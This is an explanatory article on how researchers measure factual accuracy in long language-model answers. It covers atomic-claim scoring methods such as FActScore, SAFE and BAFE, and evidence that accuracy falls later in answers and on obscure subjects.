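# How factual accuracy falls over the course of long language model answers

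## How the accuracy of a long answer is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text a fragment at a time, following patterns in the very large body of text it was trained on. People ask these models for biographies, explanations and reports hundreds of words long, and the answers often mix true statements with false ones. Since 2023, several research groups have found that the opening of an answer tends to be more accurate than the detail that follows, and that answers about obscure subjects contain more errors than answers about famous ones. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy declines over an answer, what causes the decline, and how much of it comes from their own methods of measurement.

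All of this work depends on counting errors in running text, and the usual method begins by cutting the text into very small pieces. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, give an example from a model-written biography of the performer Ylona Garcia. One sentence of it names three television programmes in which she had supposedly appeared. The annotated version breaks that sentence into eight statements and labels each against Wikipedia:

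| Atomic claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several television shows | Supported |
| *ASAP* featured Garcia | Supported |
| The name *ASAP* is short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television show | Supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* featured Garcia | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* is a television show | Irrelevant |
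| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* featured Garcia | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television show | Irrelevant |

Each row is an atomic claim, a short statement that carries one piece of information and can be checked on its own. Factual precision is the share of an answer's atomic claims that a chosen knowledge source supports. If this sentence were the whole biography, its factual precision would be 4 out of 8, or 50%.

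Claims labeled "irrelevant" lower the answer's score. *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show, but that statement belongs in Garcia's biography only if she appeared in the show, and the annotators found no support for that. Two mistakes therefore make four claims count as failures. The equally trivial statement that *ASAP* is a TV show counts as a success, because Garcia did appear in *ASAP*. If the annotators had dropped irrelevant claims from the count, the same sentence would have scored 4 out of 6, or 67%.

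### Why the sentence is too coarse a unit

Marking whole sentences right or wrong would take less work, but many sentences are partly right. In the biographies that Min and colleagues collected from ChatGPT in 2023, a sentence held 4.4 atomic claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones. Some earlier researchers added a label for partial support, which is subjective and can lead annotators to disagree. Others failed any sentence that contained an error, so the Garcia sentence would score zero, as if the model had invented all of it.

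The strict rule can also make accuracy appear to fall over an answer when it hasn't. Suppose each claim a model writes has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. A sentence with two claims will then be wholly right 81% of the time, and a sentence with six claims only 53% of the time. If the model puts more claims into its later sentences, its sentence-level score will fall towards the end even if its claims are just as reliable. Counting atomic claims removes this distortion.

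### The FActScore formula

Min and colleagues named their measure FActScore. Let *y* be one answer, *A<sub>y</sub>* the list of its atomic claims, and *C* the source of knowledge. The factual precision of the answer is

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{\text{number of claims in } A_y}$$

The score of a model *M* over a set of prompts *X* is the average of those values, taken only over the prompts that the model answered:

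$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\,[\,f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\,]$$

Because the average runs over answers and not over claims, an answer with five claims weighs as much as an answer with sixty.

The definition assumes that there is no room for debate about whether the source supports a claim. It also assumes that every claim matters equally, so a wrong birth year counts no more than a wrong remark about a minor film, and that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions reasonably well, which is why so much of the evidence concerns biographies. Contested history or literary judgement would not meet them. Because the formula measures whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, a true claim that the source omits counts as an error.

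The condition "responds" excludes abstentions, in which a model refuses to answer or says that it does not know. In the published figures for ChatGPT, 50.0% of the outcomes across all prompts were supported claims, 27.5% unsupported claims, 8.3% irrelevant claims and 14.2% abstentions. Dividing 50.0 by the 85.8% that remain without the abstentions gives 58.3%, the score that Min and colleagues report. This match also confirms that irrelevant claims stay in the denominator. Counting each abstention as a zero would have lowered ChatGPT's score to 50.0%.

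### How people do the scoring

The original study used 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread evenly across five levels of fame and four regions of the world so the researchers could compare well-known subjects with obscure ones. They gave the prompt "Tell me a bio of [name]" for each person to three systems of the time, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine. They then used simple rules to filter out responses in which a system declined to answer.

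Annotators next split each biography into atomic claims. To save time, they edited a draft by InstructGPT, splitting its claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. A separate group of freelance fact-checkers, who had passed a two-hour qualification test, labelled the claims. They set aside any that were clearly unrelated to the prompt, then searched English Wikipedia to check the rest. The work cost about $4 per biography.

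Two people labelled the same claims in a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. Most of the disagreements that Min and colleagues examined involved debatable claims, such as the statement that Gerhard Fischer is an inventor. Wikipedia calls him an inventor and credits him with a patent on the metal detector, but someone else had invented the device decades earlier. The final scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. All three systems are long out of date, and the scores are now of interest mainly because later work copied the procedure.

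### How a program does the scoring

Checking a biography by hand costs $4, so few laboratories can test many models this way. Min and colleagues therefore built an automatic estimator in which a second language model acts as the verifier, the person, model or procedure that decides whether a source supports a claim. InstructGPT splits the answer into atomic claims. For each claim, a retrieval program finds the five most relevant passages on the subject's Wikipedia page. The verifier then receives the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". One variant adds a test that hides each word-fragment of the claim in turn and estimates from Wikipedia text how probable the hidden fragment is. This variant accepts the claim only if the average probability is high enough and the verifier has also answered "True".

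The estimator needs the passages to be accurate. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's claims without them, it gave a score of 82%, nearly double the human figure. With the passages, at least one variant of the estimator came within two percentage points of the human score for each of the three systems, but no single variant did so for all three. The researchers then used the estimator to score 6,500 biographies, some written by people and the rest by twelve models. Scoring them by hand would have cost $26,000.

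That two-point margin applies to the average, not to individual verdicts. A verifier that wrongly accepts ten claims and wrongly rejects ten others still gets the average exactly right. Such errors are harmless when ranking models but more serious when measuring how accuracy changes over the course of an answer, because errors that cancel over the whole answer may not cancel within its last third.

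Relying on one Wikipedia page also means that FActScore can mark true claims as unsupported. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly names Taylor Hackford as the director of one of Flaherty's films, *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's page does not mention Hackford, so FActScore marks the claim as unsupported.

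SAFE, a procedure that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the single page with Google Search. After splitting the answer into claims, it works through each of them as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the claim so that it makes sense alone. "Taylor Hackford directed the film" becomes a statement about *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore can do without this step because its verifier already has the subject's page, but a search engine needs the name.
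2. The model decides whether the claim is relevant to the original question, and discards it if not.
3. The model writes a search query, and the program sends it to Google and keeps the short extracts from the top three results. It does this five times by default.
4. The model reads the collected extracts and decides whether they support the claim.

Two groups who tested SAFE independently had reservations about it. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, ran its relevance check on five texts and found that it discarded 11% of 211 claims, although more than half of the discarded claims were relevant. SAFE also split statements too finely. From one remark about a museum, it extracted four claims: that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. A single opinion therefore counted several times in the score. Song and colleagues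 built an alternative, VeriScore, which extracts only claims that somebody could plausibly verify. It uses the neighbouring sentences as context during extraction, so it doesn't need the rewriting step. Some statements still lose their meaning when divided, such as the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct.

The other objection to SAFE is that it is slow and expensive. Zhao and colleagues found that it took almost 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer. Their own procedure, BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation), takes about seven minutes and costs $0.07. It first compares every claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page does not support a claim, a language model rewrites the claim, sends one query to Google and judges the titles and extracts of the top five results. BAFE has no relevance check. On 786 claims that three people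 had also labelled, its verdicts matched the human majority more often than those of either SAFE or FActScore, though all three procedures made mistakes. Because BAFE searches the web only for claims that Wikipedia did not support, the search can raise an answer's score but never lower it.

### Position, length and added text

Once claims can be labeled, one can ask whether accuracy falls over the course of an answer. That question has at least three versions, which are easy to confuse.

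The *position effect* is the fall in factual precision from earlier to later sentences of the same answer. Researchers measure it by comparing the precision of sentences at different relative positions, meaning how far into the answer each sentence appears as a fraction of the answer's length. Min and colleagues found a decline in all three systems they tested.

The *length effect* is the fall in an answer's average factual precision when a user asks the same question but requests a longer answer. Zhao and colleagues tested it by asking GPT-4o for biographies of about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed.

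*Marginal precision* is the factual precision of only the text that a longer answer adds to a shorter one. It is arguably the most useful of the three quantities for a reader deciding whether to ask for more detail.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. Two models each write a short biography with 10 claims and a long one with 20, including all 10 from the short one.

| Supported claims | Model A | Model B |
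|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 9 of 10 (90%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Long answer | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| First half of the long answer | 8 of 10 (80%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Second half of the long answer | 8 of 10 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Claims that the long answer adds | 7 of 10 (70%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

When Model A writes a longer answer, it spreads the extra, less reliable details evenly among the sentences it would have written anyway. It has a length effect of 10 points and no position effect. Model B ends every biography, long or short, with a paragraph about the person's legacy, and its errors are concentrated there. It has a position effect of 40 points and no length effect. Readers would therefore gain nothing by trusting the opening of Model A's answers more than the ending, or by asking Model B for shorter answers to avoid errors.

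The example also shows that an average understates how weak the added text is. Model A's precision falls from 90% to 80%, which sounds mild, while only 70% of the new claims hold up. If the short answer has *N<sub>S</sub>* claims and precision *P<sub>S</sub>*, and the long one has *N<sub>L</sub>* claims and precision *P<sub>L</sub>*, then

$$\text{marginal precision} = \frac{P_L N_L - P_S N_S}{N_L - N_S}$$

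For Model A this is (0.8 × 20 − 0.9 × 10) / 10 = 0.7.

The formula is valid only when the long answer keeps every claim in the short one, and models do not write that way. Zhao and colleagues print two of GPT-4o's biographies of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru. The 100-word version gives February 2010 as the start of his service as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh. The 200-word version changes this date to 2009, which the researchers mark as an error. To measure marginal precision properly, researchers have to match the claims in the two answers one by one or have the model continue a fixed text.

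### What precision leaves out

Model A's long biography contains seven more true claims than its short one and three more false ones. Its factual precision is lower, even though it gives more correct information. Precision does not measure factual recall, which is the share of the facts an answer should contain that it does contain. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that scores well on precision. It tells how she lost her place in the line of succession but omits how she regained it and eventually became queen.

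Recall is much harder to measure, because somebody must first decide what the answer ought to contain. For most questions, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes, nobody can write out a complete list. The common substitute is a target number *K*. If an answer has *S* supported claims, then

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

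where *P* is its factual precision. With *K* set at 20, an answer consisting of one true claim has a precision of 100%, a recall of 5% and a combined score of about 0.10. An answer with 30 claims, 18 of them supported, has a precision of only 60% but a combined score of 0.72.

The substitute is crude. Song and colleagues set *K* at the median number of claims that a group of models produced, so an answer's score depends partly on which other models were in the group. When Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) changed the group in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, scores for identical answers moved by more than 0.1. Any supported claim also counts towards *K*, even if it is irrelevant to the question.

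Still, without some measure of this kind, a model can raise its score by writing less. Amatya and colleagues retrained one small model with five methods meant to make it more accurate, and had each version write 490 biographies. The version with the highest precision, 0.374 against 0.351 for the original model, had learned to answer in a few words. It produced 0.4 supported claims per biography where the original model produced 12, and its recall was 0.019 against 0.472. How empty answers are scored can matter even more. On a second set of prompts, the same version often wrote nothing checkable, and its precision was 0.101 with those answers counted as zeros and 0.781 with them left out. FActScore's rule about abstention would give a result closer to 0.781.

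Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) try to measure recall directly in *Beyond Precision*. They retrieve documents about the question, extract atomic facts from them, merge the duplicates, and have a language model rate each fact for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. Recall is the share of the highest-rated facts that the answer covers. On one set of general-knowledge prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the most claims of the six models tested and had the highest recall (44%) and the lowest precision (29%). But GPT-4o-mini, which wrote far fewer claims, covered nearly as many of the facts and had the highest precision.

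In some narrow fields, a complete list of facts exists. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, asked models to explain Formula 1 racing decisions from timing data, where a program can list every relevant pit stop, tyre change and finishing position. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision, 0.89, but covered only 46% of the facts (its recall), and it ranked last among the general-purpose models when precision and recall were weighted equally. In English, its precision was almost the same, but it covered 84% of the facts and ranked first among those models.

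## Evidence that later sentences contain more errors

Early evidence that precision falls with position comes from the human-labeled biographies behind FActScore. Min and colleagues grouped the atomic claims of InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI by relative position in the biography and calculated the factual precision of each group. For all three systems, precision was clearly lower in the later part than at the start. People checked every claim, whereas later studies mostly use programs to check claims.

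The biographies were short, though, averaging 6.2 sentences for InstructGPT, 7.9 for ChatGPT and 9.8 for PerplexityAI, so "later" here means the last few sentences of a paragraph or two. FActScore also counts irrelevant claims as failures, and PerplexityAI produced more irrelevant claims than unsupported ones, often because it copied search results that had little to do with the person. Its falling score could therefore reflect irrelevant claims as well as false ones.

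Min and colleagues gave two likely reasons for the decline. Facts that tend to come first, such as nationality and profession, appear more often in training text, and an early mistake can lead to others. They also concluded that a test with only short questions will miss errors that arise late in a long answer.

A year later, *Know When To Stop* (2024) called this pattern "semantic drift" and measured it in 500 biographical paragraphs from each of six models. Its drift score measures how cleanly a text divides into correct claims followed by incorrect ones. The scores ranged from 76.8% for Falcon-7B to 79.5% for GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 at 78.1%. The scores are not percentage-point drops in accuracy, and they barely differed between models whose factual precision ranged from 25% to 54%, so they are of little use for judging how much less accurate later sentences are.

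### Six more models, two of them nearly flat

Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, set out a procedure for drawing a position curve:

1. For each sentence, calculate the shares of its claims that are supported, unsupported and irrelevant.
2. Find the sentence's relative position. The third sentence of six stands at 50%.
3. Sort the sentences into fifths: 0–20%, 20–40% and so on.
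4. Average the shares within each fifth.

Because the last step averages over sentences, a sentence with one claim weighs as much as a sentence with ten.

Tu and colleagues first applied this to the human labels that Min and colleagues had collected for ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. Because it reuses their data, this analysis isn't an independent replication, but it does separate unsupported claims from irrelevant ones. In ChatGPT's biographies, the share of unsupported claims rose towards the end, so irrelevant remarks alone can't account for the decline.

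The new evidence came from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large. The researchers gave each model 500 names, discarded the refusals, drew 100 of the remaining biographies per model, and used an automatic version of FActScore to split the biographies into claims and check them. To test whether this program was reliable at different positions in an answer, they compared its verdicts with the human labels for the three older systems. The verdicts followed the human curve closely for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, but for PerplexityAI they matched only the trend and not the level. This partly addresses the concern that a verifier's mistakes might be concentrated in one part of an answer, at least for the older systems.

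All six models scored highest at the beginning of their biographies, although scores for Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large differed only minimally between positions. Tu and colleagues point out that the number of unsupported claims still rose considerably from start to end in these two models, and therefore warn against relying on precision alone.

The rising count of unsupported claims is weaker evidence than it looks. If precision stays level while that count rises, supported claims must be increasing at the same rate. For example, a passage with 12 supported claims and 3 unsupported ones has more unsupported claims than a passage with 8 and 2, but 80% of the claims are supported in both.

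The procedure itself may also produce part of the increase. In a six-sentence answer, the sentences have relative positions of 17%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 83% and 100%, so one falls in the first fifth and two fall in the last. In a twelve-sentence answer, two fall in the first fifth and three in the last. If the counts are totals for each fifth, the last fifth will tend to contain more claims of every kind, even when the model writes no differently there. Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large are better described as having almost no measured position effect.

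One possible reason is that Mixtral and Mistral Large seldom refused to answer. The researchers discarded 0.4% of Mixtral's answers and 5.0% of Mistral Large's, against 12.0% for GPT-4, 17.2% for Llama 3, 30.0% for Gemini and 42.0% for Claude. Models that refuse usually do so for the people they know least about, so a model that almost never refuses has to write about these people too and may make errors from the first sentence. If a biography is unreliable throughout, its accuracy has little room to fall. This explanation is conjecture, but the differences in refusal rates do mean that the six curves cover different mixtures of easy and hard subjects, so the heights of the curves don't rank the models fairly.

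### What GPT-4o gets wrong when it writes more

Zhao and colleagues measured the length effect using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They had it choose the most probable next token at every step, which keeps random variation small. They requested biographies of the 183 people from the FActScore study and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, from the humanities, the sciences and other fields.

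In the biographies, 94.5% of claims were supported at about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the descriptions of subjects other than people, the share fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. Most claims were right at every length, but between 100 and 500 words the share of unsupported claims rose from 5.5% to 9.5% in the biographies, an increase of about 1.7 times, and from 1.9% to 3.1% in the other descriptions, an increase of about 1.6 times.

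The exact accuracy levels are somewhat uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues' verifier, BAFE, disagreed with the majority of human judges on 10.7% of claims in a test. That is more than the share of GPT-4o's claims that BAFE rejected at any length. The fall in accuracy between lengths is more reliable, provided that BAFE is no stricter with the kind of claim that appears in longer answers.

In a separate experiment on the biographies, the same researchers scored the opening sentence apart from the rest:

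| Part of the biography | Factual precision | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.08% | 2.92% |
| Second sentence | 92.01% | 7.99% |
| All sentences after the first | 90.79% | 9.21% |

The last row includes the second sentence. About 60 claims followed the first sentence on average, so if five of them were in the second sentence, everything from the third sentence onwards would have a precision of about 90.7%. Precision therefore falls by five points between the first sentence and the second, and by little more than one point after that. The opening sentence is easy to get right. Zhao and colleagues give an example that states Harrison Ford's nationality, occupation and date of birth, which are among the most widely repeated facts about any public figure.

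These figures are much stronger evidence that the first sentence is more accurate than the rest than that accuracy falls steadily. They don't rule out a steady fall, since an average over about sixty claims could hide a gradual decline, or a less accurate last paragraph offset by a more accurate middle.

### How accurate the added words are

The length results also allow an estimate of marginal precision. If every stretch of text contains the same number of claims per word, word counts can stand in for the claim counts in the formula. For the 400 words that separate a 100-word biography from a 500-word one,

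$$\frac{0.905 \times 500 - 0.945 \times 100}{500 - 100} = 0.895$$

So about 89.5% of the added claims would be accurate, compared with 94.5% in the short biography. The error rate would nearly double, from 5.5% to 10.5%. For the other subjects, the same calculation gives 96.6% accuracy for the added text, compared with 98.1% for the short description.

The score at 200 words makes it possible to divide the added text further:

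| Stretch of the biography | Estimated precision |
|---|---|
| Words 1–100 | 94.5% |
| Words 101–200 | 89.9% |
| Words 201–500 | 89.4% |

Nearly all of the fall in accuracy comes just after the first hundred words, and estimated accuracy is almost level after that. Asking for 500 words instead of 200 would therefore only slightly reduce the share of claims that are correct, although the total number of errors would keep growing.

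The assumption of equal density matters little. Longer answers may contain more padding, but if the 500-word biography held only four times as many claims as the 100-word one, instead of five, the added text would still score 89.2%. A more serious weakness is that GPT-4o writes a new text at each length, so the two versions don't share the same first hundred words. The estimate therefore cannot be used to tell which sentences are less accurate, but it does limit how inaccurate they are on average. With equal density, even if 100 of the 500 words contained no errors, the other 400 would score 88.1%.

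The accurate opening sentence makes up a smaller share of a long answer, which lowers the average, but this doesn't fully explain why longer answers are less accurate. If GPT-4o's first sentence always scored 97.1% and everything after it 90.8%, whatever the length, the first sentence of a 100-word biography would have to supply 59% of the claims for the biography to score 94.5%. In the 100-word biography of Nisar Ahmad Kakru, the first sentence takes up about a sixth of the text, and its only claim is that he is a distinguished Indian jurist. The later sentences of a short answer must therefore be more accurate than those of a long one, and GPT-4o seems to make safer claims throughout when it has less room. The calculation is rough because the figures come from two separate experiments, but the gap between 59% and a sixth is wide.

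Other evidence on length is more limited. Zhao and colleagues cite the earlier SAFE paper by Wei and colleagues, which observed that precision declined over longer outputs, and a 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues, which reports no rise in errors with longer descriptions. The SAFE finding suggests that longer outputs are less precise overall, but it does not show that later sentences contain more errors.

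Varying the length of one model's answers is a much better test of how length affects accuracy than comparing different models. A model that writes longer answers may also have more factual knowledge, which can offset the effect of length. This may be why Jafari and colleagues saw a trade-off between precision and recall only in the very long answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

### When the prompt sets the order

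In the biographies above, the model chose what to mention first. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) removed that choice in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They had OpenAI's o3-mini-high write five factual questions about each of 600 Wikipedia articles, half among the most viewed and half among the least viewed, and combine each set into one longer question. They checked and corrected the questions by hand, then gave them to 16 open models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered the combined question and, separately, each of the five short questions.

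In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first requested fact to 30.1% for the fifth, or about five percentage points per fact. This decline is far steeper than GPT-4o's, but accuracy here means the share of requested facts that the model got right, not the share of its claims that are correct. The models were also small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training).

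The fixed order rules out the explanation that the models put their best facts first, but the questions may have differed in difficulty. Most of the models answered between 30% and 50% of the short questions correctly when asked them separately, while their average on the first part of the combined question was slightly above that range. Unless combining the questions somehow helped with the first one, the first questions were probably easier than the rest. This could be because o3-mini-high wrote the questions from encyclopedia articles, which begin with the basics. The 21-point fall therefore probably reflects both position and difficulty.

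### Larger models start better and fall further

The widest comparison of start and end error rates is a preprint from July 2026 by a single author. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested eleven open models from three families: Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3. They answered prompts from three collections:

- 64 biography prompts from FActScore
- 401 prompts on varied topics from LongFact++
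- 48 subjects from WildHallucinations, a collection of things that people had asked chatbots about

A Claude model extracted and labelled the claims. It searched the web for the first two collections, and for the third it compared each claim with web pages already gathered for the subject.

Chakrabarti did not read the start and end rates directly off the first and last sentences. They come from a curve fitted to all the claims. If *p* is the probability that a claim is unsupported and *t* is its relative position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the curve has the form

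$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,t + u$$

The constant *a* sets the error rate at the start, and *b* sets how fast errors increase. The term *u* differs from answer to answer, so an answer about a hard subject can have more errors throughout without distorting *b*. The fitted rates therefore describe a typical answer, not the average of all answers.

The preprint gives the rise in unsupported claims over an answer as a percentage of the starting rate. On LongFact++, 11.1% of Qwen3-32B's claims are unsupported at the start, and the rate rises by 152.8%, to about 28% (11.1% × 2.528). For Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, the rate rises by 13.9%, from 63.0% to about 72%. Qwen3-32B's rate rises by more percentage points (17, compared with 9), but its claims at the end of an answer are still far more accurate than the smaller model's at the start.

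The same conversion gives these rates of unsupported claims for the smallest and largest model in each family:

| Model | LongFact++, start → end | Biographies, start → end | WildHallucinations, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% → 72% | 97.0% → 99% | 89.0% → 92% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% → 28% | 13.8% → 45% | 45.0% → 85% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 31.9% → 45% | 44.1% → 72% | 62.7% → 91% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 13.7% → 32% | 28.3% → 35% | 51.2% → 77% |
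| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.9% → 64% | 69.4% → 94% | 76.0% → 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5% → 46% | 10.4% → 29% | 45.4% → 87% |

On LongFact++ and the biographies, the larger model in each family remains much more accurate than the smaller one through the end of the answer. On WildHallucinations, the gap narrows considerably. Qwen3-32B begins with about half the error rate of Qwen3-0.6B, but the two finish only seven percentage points apart. The WildHallucinations set is small, and Chakrabarti restricted it to subjects of middling difficulty because models get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong on the others, so their accuracy doesn't change with position. The results are therefore poor evidence of how often accuracy falls steeply, though they are good evidence that it can.

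Chakrabarti concludes that "bigger language models are less reliable" and reports that the decline in accuracy is up to 39 times as large in bigger models. That figure depends heavily on measuring the rise in errors relative to each model's starting error rate. In the biographies the models wrote, errors rose by 5.8% of their starting value for Qwen3-1.7B and by 229.6% for Qwen3-32B. But the smaller model was already wrong on 90.1% of its claims at the start, so its error rate could have risen by at most 11% of that value. In percentage points, the two rises are about 5 and 32, a sixfold difference.

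Comparing the slope *b* across models avoids this ceiling. On LongFact++, the odds that a claim is unsupported multiply by 1.5 over an answer from Qwen3-0.6B, 2.1 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 2.7 for both the 4-billion and the 8-billion, 2.2 for the 14-billion, and 3.1 for Qwen3-32B. The smallest models decline least, partly because their accuracy is already low at the start, but above 4 billion parameters the slopes give little support to a general rule that bigger models decline faster.

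The decline is better established than the rule about size. Across the biographies and LongFact++, the slope differed significantly from zero in 20 of 22 cases, and on WildHallucinations the rise was significant for 10 of the 11 models. However, all of these results depend on the Claude verifier, and no person checked its labels. Chakrabarti notes that the verifier's mistakes affect the early positions most. These mistakes can distort the relative rise, which is measured against the starting error rate. For example, if Qwen3-32B's true starting rate on LongFact++ were 14% instead of 11%, and its final rate stayed at 28%, the rise would be 100% instead of 153%.

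The shape of Qwen3-32B's decline also differs from GPT-4o's. Chakrabarti grouped the claims in each answer into five intervals and found that errors rose roughly in a straight line, with no sharp drop in accuracy followed by a plateau. The grouping may explain part of the difference, because the first interval combines the opening facts with those directly after them. The fitted curve is smooth, so it would also turn a sudden drop into a gentle slope. Qwen3-32B's biographies were also much shorter, yielding about eight claims each compared with more than sixty for GPT-4o's, though the two verifiers may not split sentences equally finely. A whole Qwen biography could correspond to the first few sentences of a GPT-4o biography, where GPT-4o's precision falls fastest.

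The two experiments also used different sampling methods. Chakrabarti had the models draw each token at random from the full probability distribution, which occasionally produces an unlikely word, while Zhao and colleagues always took the most probable token. Neither experiment can separate the effect of the sampling method from the effect of the model.

### How far the evidence reaches

None of these studies plots factual precision by position for a leading commercial model of 2026. Tu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues tested commercial models from 2024 or earlier, and Chakrabarti ran open models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) is the closest test of newer systems. Its 50-odd models include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers found that accuracy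 declined as answers grew longer, but they tested generated exercises such as multiplying matrices, not facts about the world.

A newer model's high average score would not show whether its accuracy falls over a long answer. Qwen3-32B had the highest average of the eleven models on LongFact++, with 75.2% of its claims supported, but its accuracy also fell most steeply.

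## Errors in answers about little-known subjects

Language models make more errors about little-known subjects, meaning people or things that rarely appear in their training text. Companies seldom publish that text, so researchers usually can't count how often a name occurs in it. Instead, they use a measure that should correlate with that frequency, such as the number of people who read the subject's Wikipedia page.

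Min and colleagues rated how well known each of the 183 people in the FActScore study was by counting the person's mentions in Wikipedia and the views of their own page, then using the larger count. Either count alone could make someone look more obscure than they were, because software that links names to people misses some mentions and page titles don't always match names.

| Group | Larger of the two counts |
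|---|---|
| Very rare | Under 100 |
| Rare | 100 to 999 |
| Medium | 1,000 to 9,999 |
| Frequent | 10,000 to 99,999 |
| Very frequent | 100,000 or more |

In 2023, ChatGPT's factual precision was 80% in answers about the most famous group of people and 16% in answers about the most obscure. InstructGPT and PerplexityAI also scored lower on more obscure people.

The 16% may come from very few biographies. Each group had about 37 people, and ChatGPT declined to write about 26 of the 183 people. If all 26 were in the most obscure group, that group would have only about 11 biographies.

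Gaps in Wikipedia could also have lowered the score. The researchers searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about people in the two most obscure groups. Three were true, including a claim that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, which Wikipedia did not mention. If a tenth of the unsupported claims in the most obscure group were true, its score would rise from 16% to about 24%. Thirty claims is a small sample, but even if a quarter of the unsupported claims were true, the score would reach only 37%. Missing evidence therefore can't explain most of the gap.

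### Why searching the web did not solve the problem

Although PerplexityAI could search the web, its precision for the most obscure people was half its precision for the most famous. The relative drop was 64% when whole sentences were scored, because a sentence failed if any claim in it failed.

Min and colleagues contrast this with two earlier studies of short answers, by Kandpal and colleagues (2022) and Mallen and colleagues (2023). In both studies, accuracy correlated closely with how often the subject appeared in training text, but models that could look up documents also did well on rare subjects.

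Long answers may differ from short ones because they need more material. One good passage can answer a short question, but PerplexityAI's biographies contained about 41 claims on average, and there may not be that many facts online about an obscure person. This may be one reason PerplexityAI copied unrelated search results. Unrelated material appeared in about a quarter of its biographies, compared with about 1% of those by InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

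Answers about little-known people are even less accurate when the person shares a name with someone else. In one biography requested for John Estes, a sentence instead describes William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*, so every claim in it is wrong. A short question often includes a second clue, such as a profession or a film title, that helps a search engine find the right person, but the request "Tell me a bio of John Estes" gives only the name.

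A model can also find the right document and misreport it. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal et al., 2024) examined 119 unsupported claims from Command R and Command R+, two models that search the web. In 43.7% of cases, the search had found correct information and the model had failed to follow it. Irrelevant search results caused only 4.2% of the errors, and most of the rest came from the fact-checking program or from web pages that contradicted each other.

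The same study also tested subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover. It used 7,917 names from real conversations with chatbots, including people, companies, software and chemicals, and 52% of them had no Wikipedia page among their search results. The researchers checked the models' descriptions against web pages. All eight models compared did worse on the names without a Wikipedia page, including the two Command R models, which could search. As names became more unusual on a separate measure, accuracy fell less for models with search than for those without. This partly agrees with the short-answer studies, since search reduced the effect of rarity but did not remove it.

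The Wikipedia comparison used a strict score, which gives an answer 1 point if every claim is correct and 0 if any claim is wrong or the model refuses. Refusals could explain some of the fall, but they are unlikely to be the main reason, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the largest falls and refused only 3% and 5% of all requests.

### Rivers, disasters and cars

Newer work has tested whether the pattern extends beyond biographies and older models. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and two much smaller models to describe 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They ranked the subjects in each field by their English Wikipedia page views in 2024, then divided them into three groups with equal total views. The most popular group of rivers contained only 81, including the Yangtze and the Jordan.

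| Factual precision, most popular → least popular | GPT-5 | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74% → 50% | 58% → 25% | 61% → 27% |
| Natural disasters | 88% → 63% | 72% → 43% | 74% → 42% |
| Car models | 77% → 63% | 53% → 32% | 58% → 35% |

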